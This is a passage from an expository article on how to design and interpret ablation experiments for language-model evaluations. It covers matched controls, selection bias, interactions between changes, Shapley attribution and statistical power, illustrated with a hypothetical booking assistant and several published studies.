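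| The model settles on an answer before it considers its confidence | Ask for the confidence first and the decision afterwards |
| The words "Provide your best answer", which were in both prompts, outweigh the new instruction | Delete those words |
| The model doesn't treat abstaining as a real option | Tell it to abstain on every question and see whether it does |

The missing threshold is probably the most important of these. The full prompt told models to abstain if they were "not confident enough", but left them to work out how much was enough. If stating the threshold improved scores a lot, that would suggest the models had trouble working it out. Testing several wordings of the instruction would also help, since another might work where one fails. The experimenter could also check whether the models that write out their reasoning ever compared their confidence with the penalty.

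If a model abstained when told to abstain on every question but kept answering under all the other changes, a strong tendency to answer would become a much better explanation. Wang and colleagues also describe the failure as an inability to turn uncertainty into decisions. That is a different claim, because a model might be able to apply the rule and still answer because of this tendency.

They also applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves, and most scores improved. They take this to mean that the models had useful information and didn't act on it. But on the very hard questions with high penalties, all ten models still averaged below zero. A model that never answered would have scored zero, so much of the improvement may have come just from answering less often.

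### Comparing four ways to remove a goal

An experimenter can also leave the request in place and state that it earns no points, or hide the messages that show how well the model is meeting it. With the two methods already described, this gives four options:

| Method | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the goal | The primary goal and its checker | The prompt gets shorter, and tools or messages tied to the goal may disappear |
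| Tell the model to ignore it | The original task, tools and feedback | The prompt names the goal again and contradicts the earlier request |
| Give it zero weight in the stated score | The request, tools and feedback | The model has no stated reward for meeting the goal |
| Remove its feedback | The request and the stated score | The model no longer sees how well it is meeting the goal |

Replacing the goal text, as Fish and colleagues did, is a form of deletion that also adds new wording.

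Giving the competing goal **zero weight** in the score avoids a direct contradiction. The experimenter could leave the request for a summary in place and add "Only the choice of trip counts towards your score" to the prompt. But the assistant may still write the summary because the user asked for it. Stated scores can also have little influence. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a penalty of 100 led to hardly more abstention than a penalty of 0.1. The experimenter therefore has to check compliance as carefully as with an instruction to ignore the goal.

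**Removing the feedback** tests only the feedback's effect. If hiding the warning about the empty box raises the booking score, the warning was part of the problem, but the request may still be lowering the score. The drift scores in the investment simulation measure a similar effect by comparing runs with and without the messages about the competing goal. Those messages were the main source of the goal, so removing them nearly removed the goal itself. In the booking tasks, the request comes from the prompt, so hiding the warning leaves the request in place and may only make the assistant write worse summaries.

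Deleting the second goal is best when the software works the same way without it. When it doesn't, telling the model to ignore the goal leaves the software unchanged, but the result is informative only if the model follows the instruction.

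## Control conditions for tests of interference

Experimenters can also look for interference by adding a demand to a task the model already does. In the booking example, adding the summary request would lower the number of best trips booked from 84 to 72, the same 6-point difference as before.

However, adding a request also makes the prompt longer and gives the model more to write, and the model may now fail tasks it first solved by luck. Any of these side effects can lower the score even if the two goals don't interfere. A matched control reproduces one of them without adding the request. The irrelevant fact played a similar role when the experimenter supplied the value of time.

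### Matching the length of the prompt and the answer

One control for the booking assistant replaces the summary request with an equally long passage that asks for nothing, such as a description of how the travel company stores its records. Another asks the assistant to write out the numbers from 1 to 100, which takes about as much writing as a summary but no thought about the trip. Suppose the results are:

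| Condition | Length of prompt | Extra writing | Best trip booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary request | Shorter | None | 84 (42%) |
| Irrelevant passage | As in the baseline | None | 82 (41%) |
| Request to write out numbers | As in the baseline | A list of numbers | 80 (40%) |
| Summary request (baseline) | As in the baseline | A summary | 72 (36%) |

The longer prompt and the extra writing would then explain 2 of the 6 points, and having to compose a summary would explain the other 4. But each of the first three rows differs from the next by eight tasks or fewer, and the two controls account for only two tasks each. The experimenter would have to run each condition several times before trusting this split.

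The irrelevant passage must also be unlikely to distract the assistant. Shi and colleagues lowered arithmetic scores by adding a single irrelevant sentence, so a passage about other trips might itself be distracting. The control score would then be too low, and the experimenter would underestimate the interference.

### Selecting tasks the model has already solved

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) added constraints that each model had already met without being asked. They gave 21 models mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions that require combining several facts, and kept only the items each model solved. They turned features of the model's correct answer into constraints. For example, if the answer never used the word "metal", the new prompt might forbid that word.

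Each item received five constraints, one each on method, length, style, keywords and structure. The model then tried the item again. Its SUSTAINSCORE is the share of these items that it still solved:

| Model | Mathematics | Questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5% | 58.4% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
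| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average of all the models. In one of its failures, it had to add up the crabs that three people owned. It correctly worked out 40, 36 and 46, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

The model's first answer solved the problem and met the constraints, so the constraints don't rule out a correct solution. Qi and colleagues checked 200 of the constraints by hand and found that 195 matched the original answer. A loss caused by the constraints would therefore nearly always be interference rather than a trade-off.

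Testing a constraint only on problems the model solved without it can exaggerate the loss. Suppose a model has a 0.8 probability of solving each of 200 problems on any run. It solves about 160 on the first run. If it tries those 160 again with exactly the same prompt, it solves about 128, so its score on them falls from 100% to 80% without any added constraint. It would also now solve about 32 of the 40 problems it failed the first time, but the retest excludes them.

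This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of results selected for being high to be lower when repeated. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, independently on each run, the expected score on a plain rerun of the selected problems is

Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ.

If a model is rerun on only the problems it solved the first time, its expected score is 100% only if it always gets the same problems right. If it solves half the problems in the full set with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, its expected score on the rerun is (0.9² + 0.5²) / (0.9 + 0.5) = 1.06 / 1.4, or about 76%.

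Selection also exaggerates a real effect. When the experimenter removed the summary from the booking tasks, the assistant solved 20 tasks it had failed with the summary and failed 8 it had solved. So of the 84 tasks it solved without the summary, it solved 64 with it, a loss of 24% when scored the way Qi and colleagues score their models. Across all 200 tasks, its successes fall from 84 to 72, a loss of 14%. The first calculation exaggerates the loss because it leaves out the 8 tasks that the assistant solved only when it had a summary to write.

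Qi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. This should make the results of rerunning the same prompt much more consistent, but it doesn't remove luck. A model may have solved a problem only because of how the problem happened to be worded, and any added text gives it a new chance to go wrong.

### Separating luck, wording and length

Qi and colleagues did test whether the longer prompt was to blame. They reworded the mathematics problems to make them as long as the versions with constraints, without adding any information, and ran six models on them:

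| Model | Longer paraphrase | Five constraints | Share of the loss that appears without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 58% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 70% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 52% |

Qwen2.5-7B lost 7.3 points on the paraphrases and 13.5 with the constraints, so more than half of its loss appeared without any constraints. Across the six models, the share is about half. The paper nevertheless describes the loss on the paraphrases as negligible.

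The constraints lowered every model's score by a further 2.9 to 8.0 points. This drop is better evidence of interference than the SUSTAINSCORE, because both versions of each problem are new to the model and the selection isn't biased toward either.

The paraphrase differs from the original in its wording and its length, and it is also a second attempt. Two more controls would separate these:

- **The original prompt again, unchanged.** Any loss here is random variation between runs.
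- **A paraphrase of the same length as the original.** Any further loss comes from the change of wording, which also reveals lucky successes in a model that always answers the same prompt the same way.

Qi and colleagues report neither. The extra length would explain all of the 7.3-point gap if Qwen2.5-7B scored 100% on paraphrases of the original length, and none of it if the model scored 92.7%.

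Wording can matter this much. When Qi and colleagues kept the constraints but used a template that told the model to think first and then write an answer that met the constraints, GLM-Z1-32B's score fell from 89.9% to 77.9%. The other five models' scores changed by at most 2.1 points.

On mathematics, the 15 models with up to 72 billion parameters averaged between 87.5% and 90.4% with a single constraint, depending on its type, and 87.0% with all five. One constraint of any kind lowered the score by about ten points, and adding the other four lowered it only slightly further. We would expect this pattern if much of the loss came from lucky successes, because the first change to the prompt would already expose most of them. But we would also expect it if interference set in fully with the first constraint.

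Luck explains the results on code less well. Given a single constraint, the same models averaged 87.4% when it concerned structure and 70.0% when it concerned keywords, and luck shouldn't depend so much on the type of constraint.

Even there, the loss may not mean that the model programs worse. One task asked for a function with a particular name, and a constraint asked for the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the correct logic but added "close" to the function's name, so a test that calls the function by its original name would fail. The model could have met both requirements by putting "close" in a variable name, so the mistake counts as interference, but the constraint interfered with the function's name rather than its logic.

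The simplest way to avoid the selection problem is to keep every task and compare scores across all of them. An experimenter who wants only tasks within the model's ability can use one set of runs to choose them and a separate set to measure the baseline.

### A rule added to one problem or to three

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) studies whether models forget a formatting rule while they work on another task. The idea comes from research on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The abstract also reports that formatting rules can reduce accuracy on the task itself, with one model's score on school mathematics falling from 93% to 27%.

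The model is OpenAI's o4-mini. It scored 93.3% when it had one problem and no rule, and 26.7% when it had three problems and a rule. Two things changed at once:

| | No rule | Formatting rule |
|---|---|---|
| One problem | 93.3% | 85.9% |
| Three problems | Not reported | 26.7% |

Adding the rule to one problem lowered o4-mini's score by 7.4 points. Going from one problem to three, with a rule in both cases, lowered it by 59.2 points. Without a score for three problems and no rule, we can't tell how much of the second drop involves the rule. If that score were also about 27%, the rule would have done no further harm, but if it were about 90%, the rule would have lowered the score far more with three problems than with one.

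All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the whole drop in score, since a model with an independent 85.9% chance of solving each of three problems would solve all three 63% of the time. Mittal suggests that o4-mini used reasoning on the format that it needed for the mathematics. But it scored 53.7% with five problems, twice its score with three, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that more work leaves less reasoning for each part.

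The scoring may be at fault. The checker took the last number in the response as the answer, but a response with several answers and a prescribed format might end with some other number. The responses also had a limit of 2,048 tokens, though that limit should have hurt the five-problem prompts more. Reading the failed responses would be a sensible first step.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) repeats the figures as an example of a formatting requirement lowering performance on the task itself, and doesn't mention that the number of problems changed. The same paper criticises earlier studies for changing the difficulty of their instructions along with the number.

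Mittal's results on single questions are a fairer test. Adding a rule lowered the three models' scores by 3 to 11 points on mathematics and by 6 to 10 on multiple-choice questions, but by less than 1 on trivia. The comparison still lacks a matched control, because the prompts with a rule also emphasised it and ended with a reminder.

The main experiment, on forgetting, has a different problem, because adding a task to a prompt can change what the prompt's rules apply to. Mittal added a second task to prompts that already contained a writing task and a rule. o4-mini followed the rule in 86.1% of cases without the second task and in 66.7% when it also had five mathematics problems to solve. One prompt asked for a song that finished with "Peace!" and no words after it, and the second task was to summarize a news article. o4-mini ended the song correctly and went on to the summary, but the checker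 recorded a failure.

It's debatable whether the model forgot anything here. A control could keep the same two tasks but put the article first and the song last. A model that did them in that order could satisfy the checker without special effort.

Mittal also reports that a reminder restored most of the lost compliance, with average gains of 13 to 18 points. But the prompts with the reminder also left out the original writing task and gave the rule its own heading. In a separate experiment with one to five rules, Mittal varied only the reminder, and the average gains were 2 to 6 points. The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the reminder alone probably didn't produce the whole gain in the first experiment.

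### The same text with and without a second task

Adding a second task without changing the text that the model reads gives a cleaner comparison. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, did this with questions about sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender." A reader who relies on grammar will understand this correctly, but one who relies on common sense may assume that the bartender did the blending. There were three conditions:

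- In the single task, the model read the sentence and answered a question about it.
- In the noisy single task, pieces of addition problems appeared between the words, and the model had to ignore them.
- In the dual task, the model read the same kind of cluttered text but had to solve the additions before answering the question.

The difference between the first two conditions measures the effect of the clutter, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of having to do the additions. Emura and Sugawara also gave a small version of the test to people, and kept the results of 14 of them:

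| Sentence | Single | Noisy single | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |

Accuracy on implausible sentences was 17 points lower in the dual task than in the single task, but it was already 8 points lower in the noisy condition, where people only had to ignore the additions. Without that condition, we would have attributed all 17 points to the second task.

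Emura and Sugawara were mainly interested in whether a second task makes readers rely more on common sense. They measured this with

D = (P − I in the dual task) − (P − I in the noisy single task),

where P and I are the accuracies on plausible and implausible sentences. A general loss of accuracy lowers both and cancels out. For the people, the gap between P and I was 6.4 points in the dual task and 3.5 in the noisy one, so D was 2.9 points, though the sample was too small for a statistical test.

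Of the seven language models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to have a wider gap in the dual task than in either of the others. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 did worse with the clutter but generally showed no significant further loss when they also had to do the additions. Comparing only the single and dual tasks would have shown the same effect for all seven. But on questions whose correct answer was "yes", all seven had a wider gap in the dual task.

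This study also selected on past success by dropping sentence types on which a model's single-task accuracy was below 80%. That favours the single-task score but shouldn't favour either cluttered condition over the other. Emura and Sugawara also dropped trials with wrong additions, which occurred only in the dual task. This second filter is more of a concern, because it hides some of the interference if a model tends to misread the sentence when it gets the additions wrong.

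One remaining difference between the two cluttered conditions is that in the dual task the model writes out its sums before it answers, so it has more to write and the question comes later. Asking the model to copy the numbers without adding them would control for this.

### Repeating the measurement

Even a good control can mislead if the experimenter runs each condition only once. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured models' counting capacity, the length up to which a model usually gives the exact number of identical items in a list. The capacity was 89 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 352 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

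They then put a second task in the prompt before the items to see whether it lowered the capacity. In one task, the model had to apply a rule to a row or grid of digits. In another, it had to follow a chain of pointers, in which each entry gives the location of the next. One control was a grid of matched length with its answer printed in the prompt, so the model had as much to read but almost nothing to work out. The other control was a passage with a simple reading question.

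To find the capacity, Dai and Fan scanned through sequences of increasing length. They first ran one scan per condition, then repeated several conditions five times:

| Model and second task | Change in capacity, one scan | Change in capacity, mean of five scans |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, rule on a row | −36% | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, rule on a row | −28% | −8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, rule on a grid | −21% | −19% |
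| Claude Sonnet 5, chain of pointers | −29% | −33% |

The two losses from the row rule looked as convincing as the others after one scan. With five scans, neither was larger than the changes under the controls, which ranged from −10% to +3%. Setting the temperature to 0 wouldn't have solved this for every model, because 33 of the 205 models in the wider study ignored that setting.

The loss from the grid rule is also doubtful. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 19% compared with counting alone, but it also lost 9% under the length-matched control, and Dai and Fan could not statistically distinguish the two losses. The remaining case is the chain of pointers, which lowered Claude Sonnet 5's capacity far more than the controls did in all five scans.

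This last result is strong evidence of interference but does little to identify its cause. Dai and Fan suspected that counting draws on a limited ability to keep track of something that the model can't usefully write down. Following a chain of pointers shouldn't need that ability, because the model can write down its place in the chain, and their protocol originally listed this task as a control. They accept that the results don't distinguish a shared capacity from other kinds of interference between two tasks.

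They also scored the second task. With the grid rule, Claude Sonnet 5 kept 89% of its counting capacity but answered only 65% of the grid questions correctly, so scoring only the counting would have missed most of the loss in performance.

### Combining the best instructions

Selection can also inflate the starting point when an experimenter chooses instructions instead of tasks. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) tested whether instructions that work well separately interfere with each other in one prompt. They used Qwen3-8B to rate summaries of news articles for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They measured the Spearman correlation between the model's ratings and experts' ratings, which is 1 if both rank the summaries identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

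Other language models rewrote the instruction for each criterion over 12 rounds, in three runs. The average correlation reached 0.305 with a separate prompt for each criterion. Darshan and Divekar then put the best instruction for each criterion into a single prompt, and the average correlation fell to 0.220.

The 0.305 is probably too high. It comes from the best round, and Darshan and Divekar chose both that round and the four instructions by their scores on the test summaries. The highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so we should expect a somewhat lower score on new summaries, even with separate prompts.

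The combined prompt also asked for four ratings at once, while the separate prompts each asked for one. The study controlled for this difference by using a generic instruction to rate from 1 to 5. With that instruction, the model scored 0.274 when it rated each criterion separately and 0.284 when it rated all four together, so asking for four ratings did no apparent harm.

The generic four-criterion prompt is also a fairer starting point, because nobody picked it for its score. The combined prompt scored 0.064 below it, instead of 0.085. Selection can't easily explain this smaller loss, because choosing instructions by their test scores should, if anything, have helped the combined prompt. Darshan and Divekar tried five other ways of choosing the instructions, and the combined prompts scored between 0.120 and 0.232, all below 0.284, so the best instructions did work badly together.

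Darshan and Divekar think the main reason is that the instructions differed greatly in length. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction still had about four, and they suggest that the long instructions drew attention away from the short ones. The scores for each criterion don't fit this explanation well. Relevance had the shortest instruction, yet its correlation rose from 0.208 with the generic prompt to 0.257 with the combined one. The correlation for consistency fell from 0.256 to 0.105.

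A matched control could test the explanation directly by keeping the four generic instructions and adding about 800 tokens of neutral text to the fluency instruction. If the average fell to around 0.22, length alone would be enough to cause the loss. If it stayed near 0.284, the cause would more likely be what the instructions told the model to do.

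## Running both ablations together

If an experimenter states the value of time in one run and drops the summary in another, each run tests one change while the other obstacle is still there. Making both changes in a third run shows how much each one helps once the other obstacle is gone.

### Results from all four conditions

Suppose the experimenter tests a newer version of the booking assistant on the same 200 tasks. Its baseline score happens to match the old version's, but it responds differently to the two changes:

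| | Summary required | No summary |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time hidden | 72 (36%) | 96 (48%) |
| Value of time stated | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |

Stating the value in the prompt raises the score by 24 points if the assistant still has to write the summary, and by 32 if it doesn't. Dropping the summary raises the score by 12 points if the prompt omits the value, and by 20 if the prompt states it.

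Separate ablations would find only the gains of 24 and 12 points. Adding these gains to the baseline predicts a score of 72% with both changes, but the actual score is 80%. Starting from the combined condition and undoing one change at a time overestimates their combined effect. The losses of 32 and 20 points add up to 52, but the combined condition is only 44 points above the baseline.

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one change depends on whether the experimenter has made the other:

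Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 80 − 60 − 48 + 36 = 8 points.

The interaction is the same whichever change it is calculated for, since 32 − 24 and 20 − 12 are both 8. A positive interaction means that the changes' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that it is smaller.

The residual gap in the combined condition is 40 tasks, which neither change can fix.

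### Dividing the gain between the two changes

How much of the 44-point gain is credited to each change depends on which is made first. If the experimenter states the value first, that adds 24 points, and dropping the summary then adds 20. If the experimenter drops the summary first, that adds 12 points, and stating the value then adds 32. Both divisions are correct, and nothing in the data favours one order.

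The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, settles this by averaging over all possible orders. With two changes, the averages are

stating the value: (24 + 32) / 2 = 28 points

dropping the summary: (12 + 20) / 2 = 16 points,

and they add up to 44. With k changes, the calculation needs the score for all 2ᵏ combinations. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) describes this for four parts of an agent: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Each part runs on either a fixed small model or the model under test, which makes 16 combinations.

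A Shapley value is a summary that loses information. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that one number per part can reproduce the value of every combination only if the contributions simply add up. They don't here, because adding the Shapley values of 28 and 16 to the baseline one at a time would give 64% and 52%, but the actual scores are 60% and 48%. The experimenter should therefore report all four scores alongside the Shapley values.

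### When either change is enough, or only both help

The loss of information can be severe. In each of these three patterns, the score rises from 36% to 80% and both changes have a Shapley value of 22 points:

| Pattern | Baseline | Value stated | Summary dropped | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add up | 36% | 58% | 58% | 80% | 0 |
| Either change is enough | 36% | 80% | 80% | 80% | −44 |
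| Only both together help | 36% | 36% | 36% | 80% | +44 |

The second pattern could arise if the assistant had enough room in its response to compare the offers and do one other job, but not two, so that removing either job would be enough. The third could arise if inferring the value and writing the summary each used up, on its own, the room needed for the comparison.

In the third pattern, an experimenter who changed one thing at a time from the baseline would conclude that neither the missing value nor the summary mattered. Someone who started from the combined condition and undid one change at a time would make the same mistake in the second pattern. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an extreme case of this, in which every agent in a group has an identical copy. Removing any one agent does not lower the group's performance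 because its copy does the same work, so measuring credit by removing one agent at a time gives every agent zero.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, supplied two inputs separately. They gave models a calculator and school mathematics problems padded with related but useless text. Qwen3-4B solved 52.1% of the problems. It solved 52.5% when given the evidence without the distracting text, and 89.2% when they replaced the calculator's output with the correct final answer. They concluded that the main limit was computation rather than the noisy text.

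A third possible pattern is that clean text helps only once the model can also set up the calculation. A useful combined condition for testing this would supply the right sequence of operations and leave the model to find the numbers, with and without the distracting text. Adding clean text to their second condition wouldn't test it, because a model that receives the final answer doesn't need the evidence.

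### Facts that matter only in company

In the planning benchmark by Tang and colleagues, the value of a fact depends on which other facts the agent already knows. They measured this with a quantity called regret. Suppose the agent knows a set S of the hidden facts and relies on its records for the rest. For a further fact h,

regret of h given S = min over plans x of max(loss of x without h, loss of x with h).

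The agent doesn't know whether h holds, so it chooses the plan whose worse outcome is least bad. The regret is the loss in that worse outcome. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero and asking about h can't improve the decision.

Tang and colleagues calculated the standalone regret, for an agent that knows only the records, and the conditional regret, for an agent that knows every other hidden fact. Two facts from the shared-ride task come out in opposite orders:

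| Hidden fact | Standalone regret | Conditional regret |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |

The deadline matters a great deal to an agent that has only the records, while the ride limit doesn't matter at all. Once the agent knows everything else, the deadline hardly matters, perhaps because the other facts already lead it towards a plan that brings vehicle 1 back early. The ride limit becomes important, presumably because the other facts lead to plans with longer rides. Ablations that started from the records would therefore rank these two facts in the opposite order from ablations that started from full information.

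A solver computed these figures, so they contain no random variation from a language model. They describe the task rather than any model's behaviour.

A fact may have zero regret both when an agent knows none of the other facts and when it knows all of them, yet still matter when the agent knows only some. Tang and colleagues note that a zero applies only to the background against which they checked it.

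Regret also leaves out losses that no plan could avoid. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the conditional regret is zero. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and its conditional regret is 0.093.

### The order of fixes in object detection

Computer vision researchers met the problem of order earlier, in programs that draw boxes around objects in images and name them. An error-analysis toolkit for COCO, a widely used set of images, corrected one type of error after another and recorded how much each correction raised the score. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) showed that this method makes the types corrected last seem more important. Swapping the order of two corrections sharply reduced the apparent importance of one error, mistaking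 background for an object.

Their own tool corrects each type of error separately, always starting from the detector's original output. They argue that this matches how people improve detectors, since nobody eliminates one type of error completely before starting on the next.

The drawback is that the separate gains no longer sum to the combined gain. One detector scored 58.1 out of 100. Removing all its false detections raised the score by 15.9 points, and correcting all its misses raised it by 17.8. Adding those gains to the original score gives 91.8, but making both corrections gives 100. The 8.2-point difference is the interaction between the two corrections, so correcting the misses adds 17.8 points if done first and 26.0 if done second.

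Starting from the original output is sensible for a developer who wants to know what to fix next. This argument is weaker in the booking experiment, where the experimenter can create the condition in which one obstacle is completely removed. The error labels also need careful interpretation, since *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that most of the errors TIDE counts as badly placed boxes came from failures in the part of the detector that classifies objects.

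### An interaction may depend on the scale

Bolya and colleagues attribute their interaction to how the score is calculated, because removing false detections raises it more when few others remain. The 8 points in the booking example could have a similarly mundane explanation.

Suppose the assistant works out the right value of time in 60% of tasks. Suppose also that it compares the offers correctly in 60% of tasks when it has a summary to write and in 80% when it doesn't, whether or not it has the right value. It books the best trip only if it gets both steps right. Its scores would then be:

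- baseline: 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%
- value stated: 1 × 0.6 = 60%
- summary dropped: 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%
- both: 1 × 0.8 = 80%

These match the four results exactly, although in this account the summary doesn't affect how well the assistant infers the value. The interaction arises because dropping the summary can rescue a booking only if the assistant has the right value. When the value is hidden, the assistant has it right in only 60% of the tasks, so the gain is 60% of 20 points, or 12 points.

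On a ratio scale, the interaction vanishes. Stating the value multiplies the score by 5/3 with or without the summary, and dropping the summary multiplies it by 4/3 whether or not the prompt states the value. Equivalently,

0.36 × 0.80 = 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.288.

An interaction in percentage points therefore doesn't show that the two causes affect each other.

Ratios aren't automatically the right scale either. If we count failures instead of successes, the interaction returns, because stating the value removes 37.5% of failures when the summary is required (from 64% of tasks to 40%) and 62% when it isn't (from 52% to 20%). Experimenters should choose the scale before seeing the results, based on how they think the task works.

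Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If a change raises the score in one condition and lowers it in another, it will do so on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, looked for such reversals among five additions to an agent: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work. Liu ablated the system rather than the task, but interactions are calculated the same way in both cases. Liu tested all 32 combinations on questions that require several facts, and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

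With Llama 3.1 8B and a single random seed, adding reflection to an agent that had only tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.212. Adding it to an agent with tools and structured reasoning raised the score from 0.217 to 0.271. Averaged over ten seeds, reflection lowered the first agent's score by 0.040 and raised the second's by only 0.005.

Liu also fitted two formulas to the 32 scores. One added up a separate effect for each component, and it predicted left-out scores better than the other, which also had a term for every pair. Liu concludes that developers can assess the components independently, which seems too strong. Agents with tools averaged 0.204 and agents without them 0.043, so any formula that gets the effect of tools right will fit well, even if it is wrong about the other components. Fitting the formula with pairs also meant estimating 16 numbers from 32 noisy scores. Its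 worse predictions are a reason not to search for many interactions in a small dataset, but they don't rule out a particular interaction that the experimenter had in mind from the start.

### How many tasks the experiment needs

The interaction is harder to measure than either effect because it combines the random error of four scores instead of two. If we treat the runs as independent, a score p from n tasks has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and when we add or subtract scores, their variances add. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance, is the square root of their sum.

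For the 12-point effect of dropping the summary while the value is hidden, the standard error is

√[(0.36 × 0.64 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 200] = 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from about 2 to 22 points. For the interaction, the p(1 − p) terms of the four conditions add up to 0.88, so the standard error is √(0.88 / 200) = 0.066, or 6.6 points. The interval runs from −5 to 21. The data are compatible with no interaction, and also with one larger than the effect of dropping the summary.

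An experiment's power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Experimenters often aim for 80%. To detect an interaction of 8 points with that power at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.88 / 0.08² ≈ 1,080 tasks.

The same calculation for the 12-point effect gives about 260. With 200 tasks per condition, the experiment has less than a one in four chance of detecting the interaction.

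Running all four conditions is still useful because each ablation's effect, averaged over the two orders, has a standard error of 3.3 points, half that of the interaction. The average effect of dropping the summary is 16 points, with an interval from about 10 to 22.

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that can do part of this planning. The library calculates how many tasks an experiment needs to detect a given gap between two scores, and it can correct for testing several gaps at once. Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons, so the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is well above 5%. The experimenter should either correct for this or name in advance the comparisons that matter.

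### Pairing the tasks and repeating the runs

All four conditions use the same tasks, so treating the runs as independent usually overstates the uncertainty in comparisons between conditions. Some tasks are easier than others in every condition, and these differences cancel out when we compare results task by task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model in two conditions.

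Suppose that dropping the summary gained 34 tasks and lost 10, for a net gain of 24 of the 200 tasks, or 12 points. Each task contributes a difference of 1, 0 or −1. The variance of these differences is 44/200 − 0.12² = 0.206, so the standard error is √(0.206 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points instead of 4.9, with no extra runs.

For the interaction, the experimenter calculates

dᵢ = yᵢ(1,1) − yᵢ(1,0) − yᵢ(0,1) + yᵢ(0,0)

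for each task i, where y is 1 for a correct booking and 0 for a wrong one, and then averages d over the tasks. If its standard deviation were 0.8, instead of the 0.94 that independent runs would give, the experiment would need about 785 tasks instead of 1,080.

Running both ablations together only works if every condition covers the same tasks and models. In the averages that Mishra and colleagues report, the one score that the correct conflict label improved rose by 0.013 with the label alone, 0.008 with the correct notes alone, and 0.011 with both. But the first figure averages nine combinations of model and prompt, and the other two average twelve, so part of the apparent interaction could come from the three extra combinations.

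Pairing removes the variation between tasks that the conditions share, but a model may also give different answers to the same prompt. Repeated runs reduce this noise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, one run per question can detect a difference of 13.2 percentage points with 80% power, and ten runs can detect 7.5. On the same assumptions, even unlimited runs couldn't detect a difference below about 6.6 points, because the set of questions is a limited sample, so detecting smaller differences would require new tasks.

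Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the randomness, even though this may seem to take less compute. The setting can change the model's average score, and it can turn a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right. This replaces uncertainty from the answers with uncertainty from the choice of questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

An experimenter who runs each of the 200 tasks five times should also average the runs of each task and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages, rather than treat the runs as 1,000 separate tasks. Tasks that resemble each other cause a similar problem. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. If the 200 booking tasks involved only 20 users, the experimenter would have to group them by user in the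 same way.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and near either limit it stops responding to changes. If the sums in the booking tasks were so hard that the assistant almost never succeeded, neither stating the value nor dropping the summary would raise the score much. Because of this floor effect, the missing value and the summary would both look harmless, even if each would matter a great deal to an assistant that could do the sums.

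A ceiling effect alone can create an interaction. Suppose a stronger assistant scored 70% at baseline, 90% with the value stated and 88% without the summary. Adding both gains to the baseline would give 108%. Even if the assistant scored 100% with both changes, the interaction would be 100 − 90 − 88 + 70 = −8 points.

One of Mishra and colleagues' measures was how often a model correctly decided whether to answer. Their trained models were already right in 93% to 98% of cases, close to the ceiling, so it was almost inevitable that neither the notes nor the label would change this rate much. A pilot run, kept separate from the baseline runs, can identify tasks of medium difficulty.

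### When the experiment finds no difference

The interaction of 8 points isn't statistically significant with 200 tasks, but its interval reaches 21 points, so the experiment can't rule out an interaction that large. Reporting that the two changes "do not interact" would mistake a lack of precision for evidence of no interaction.
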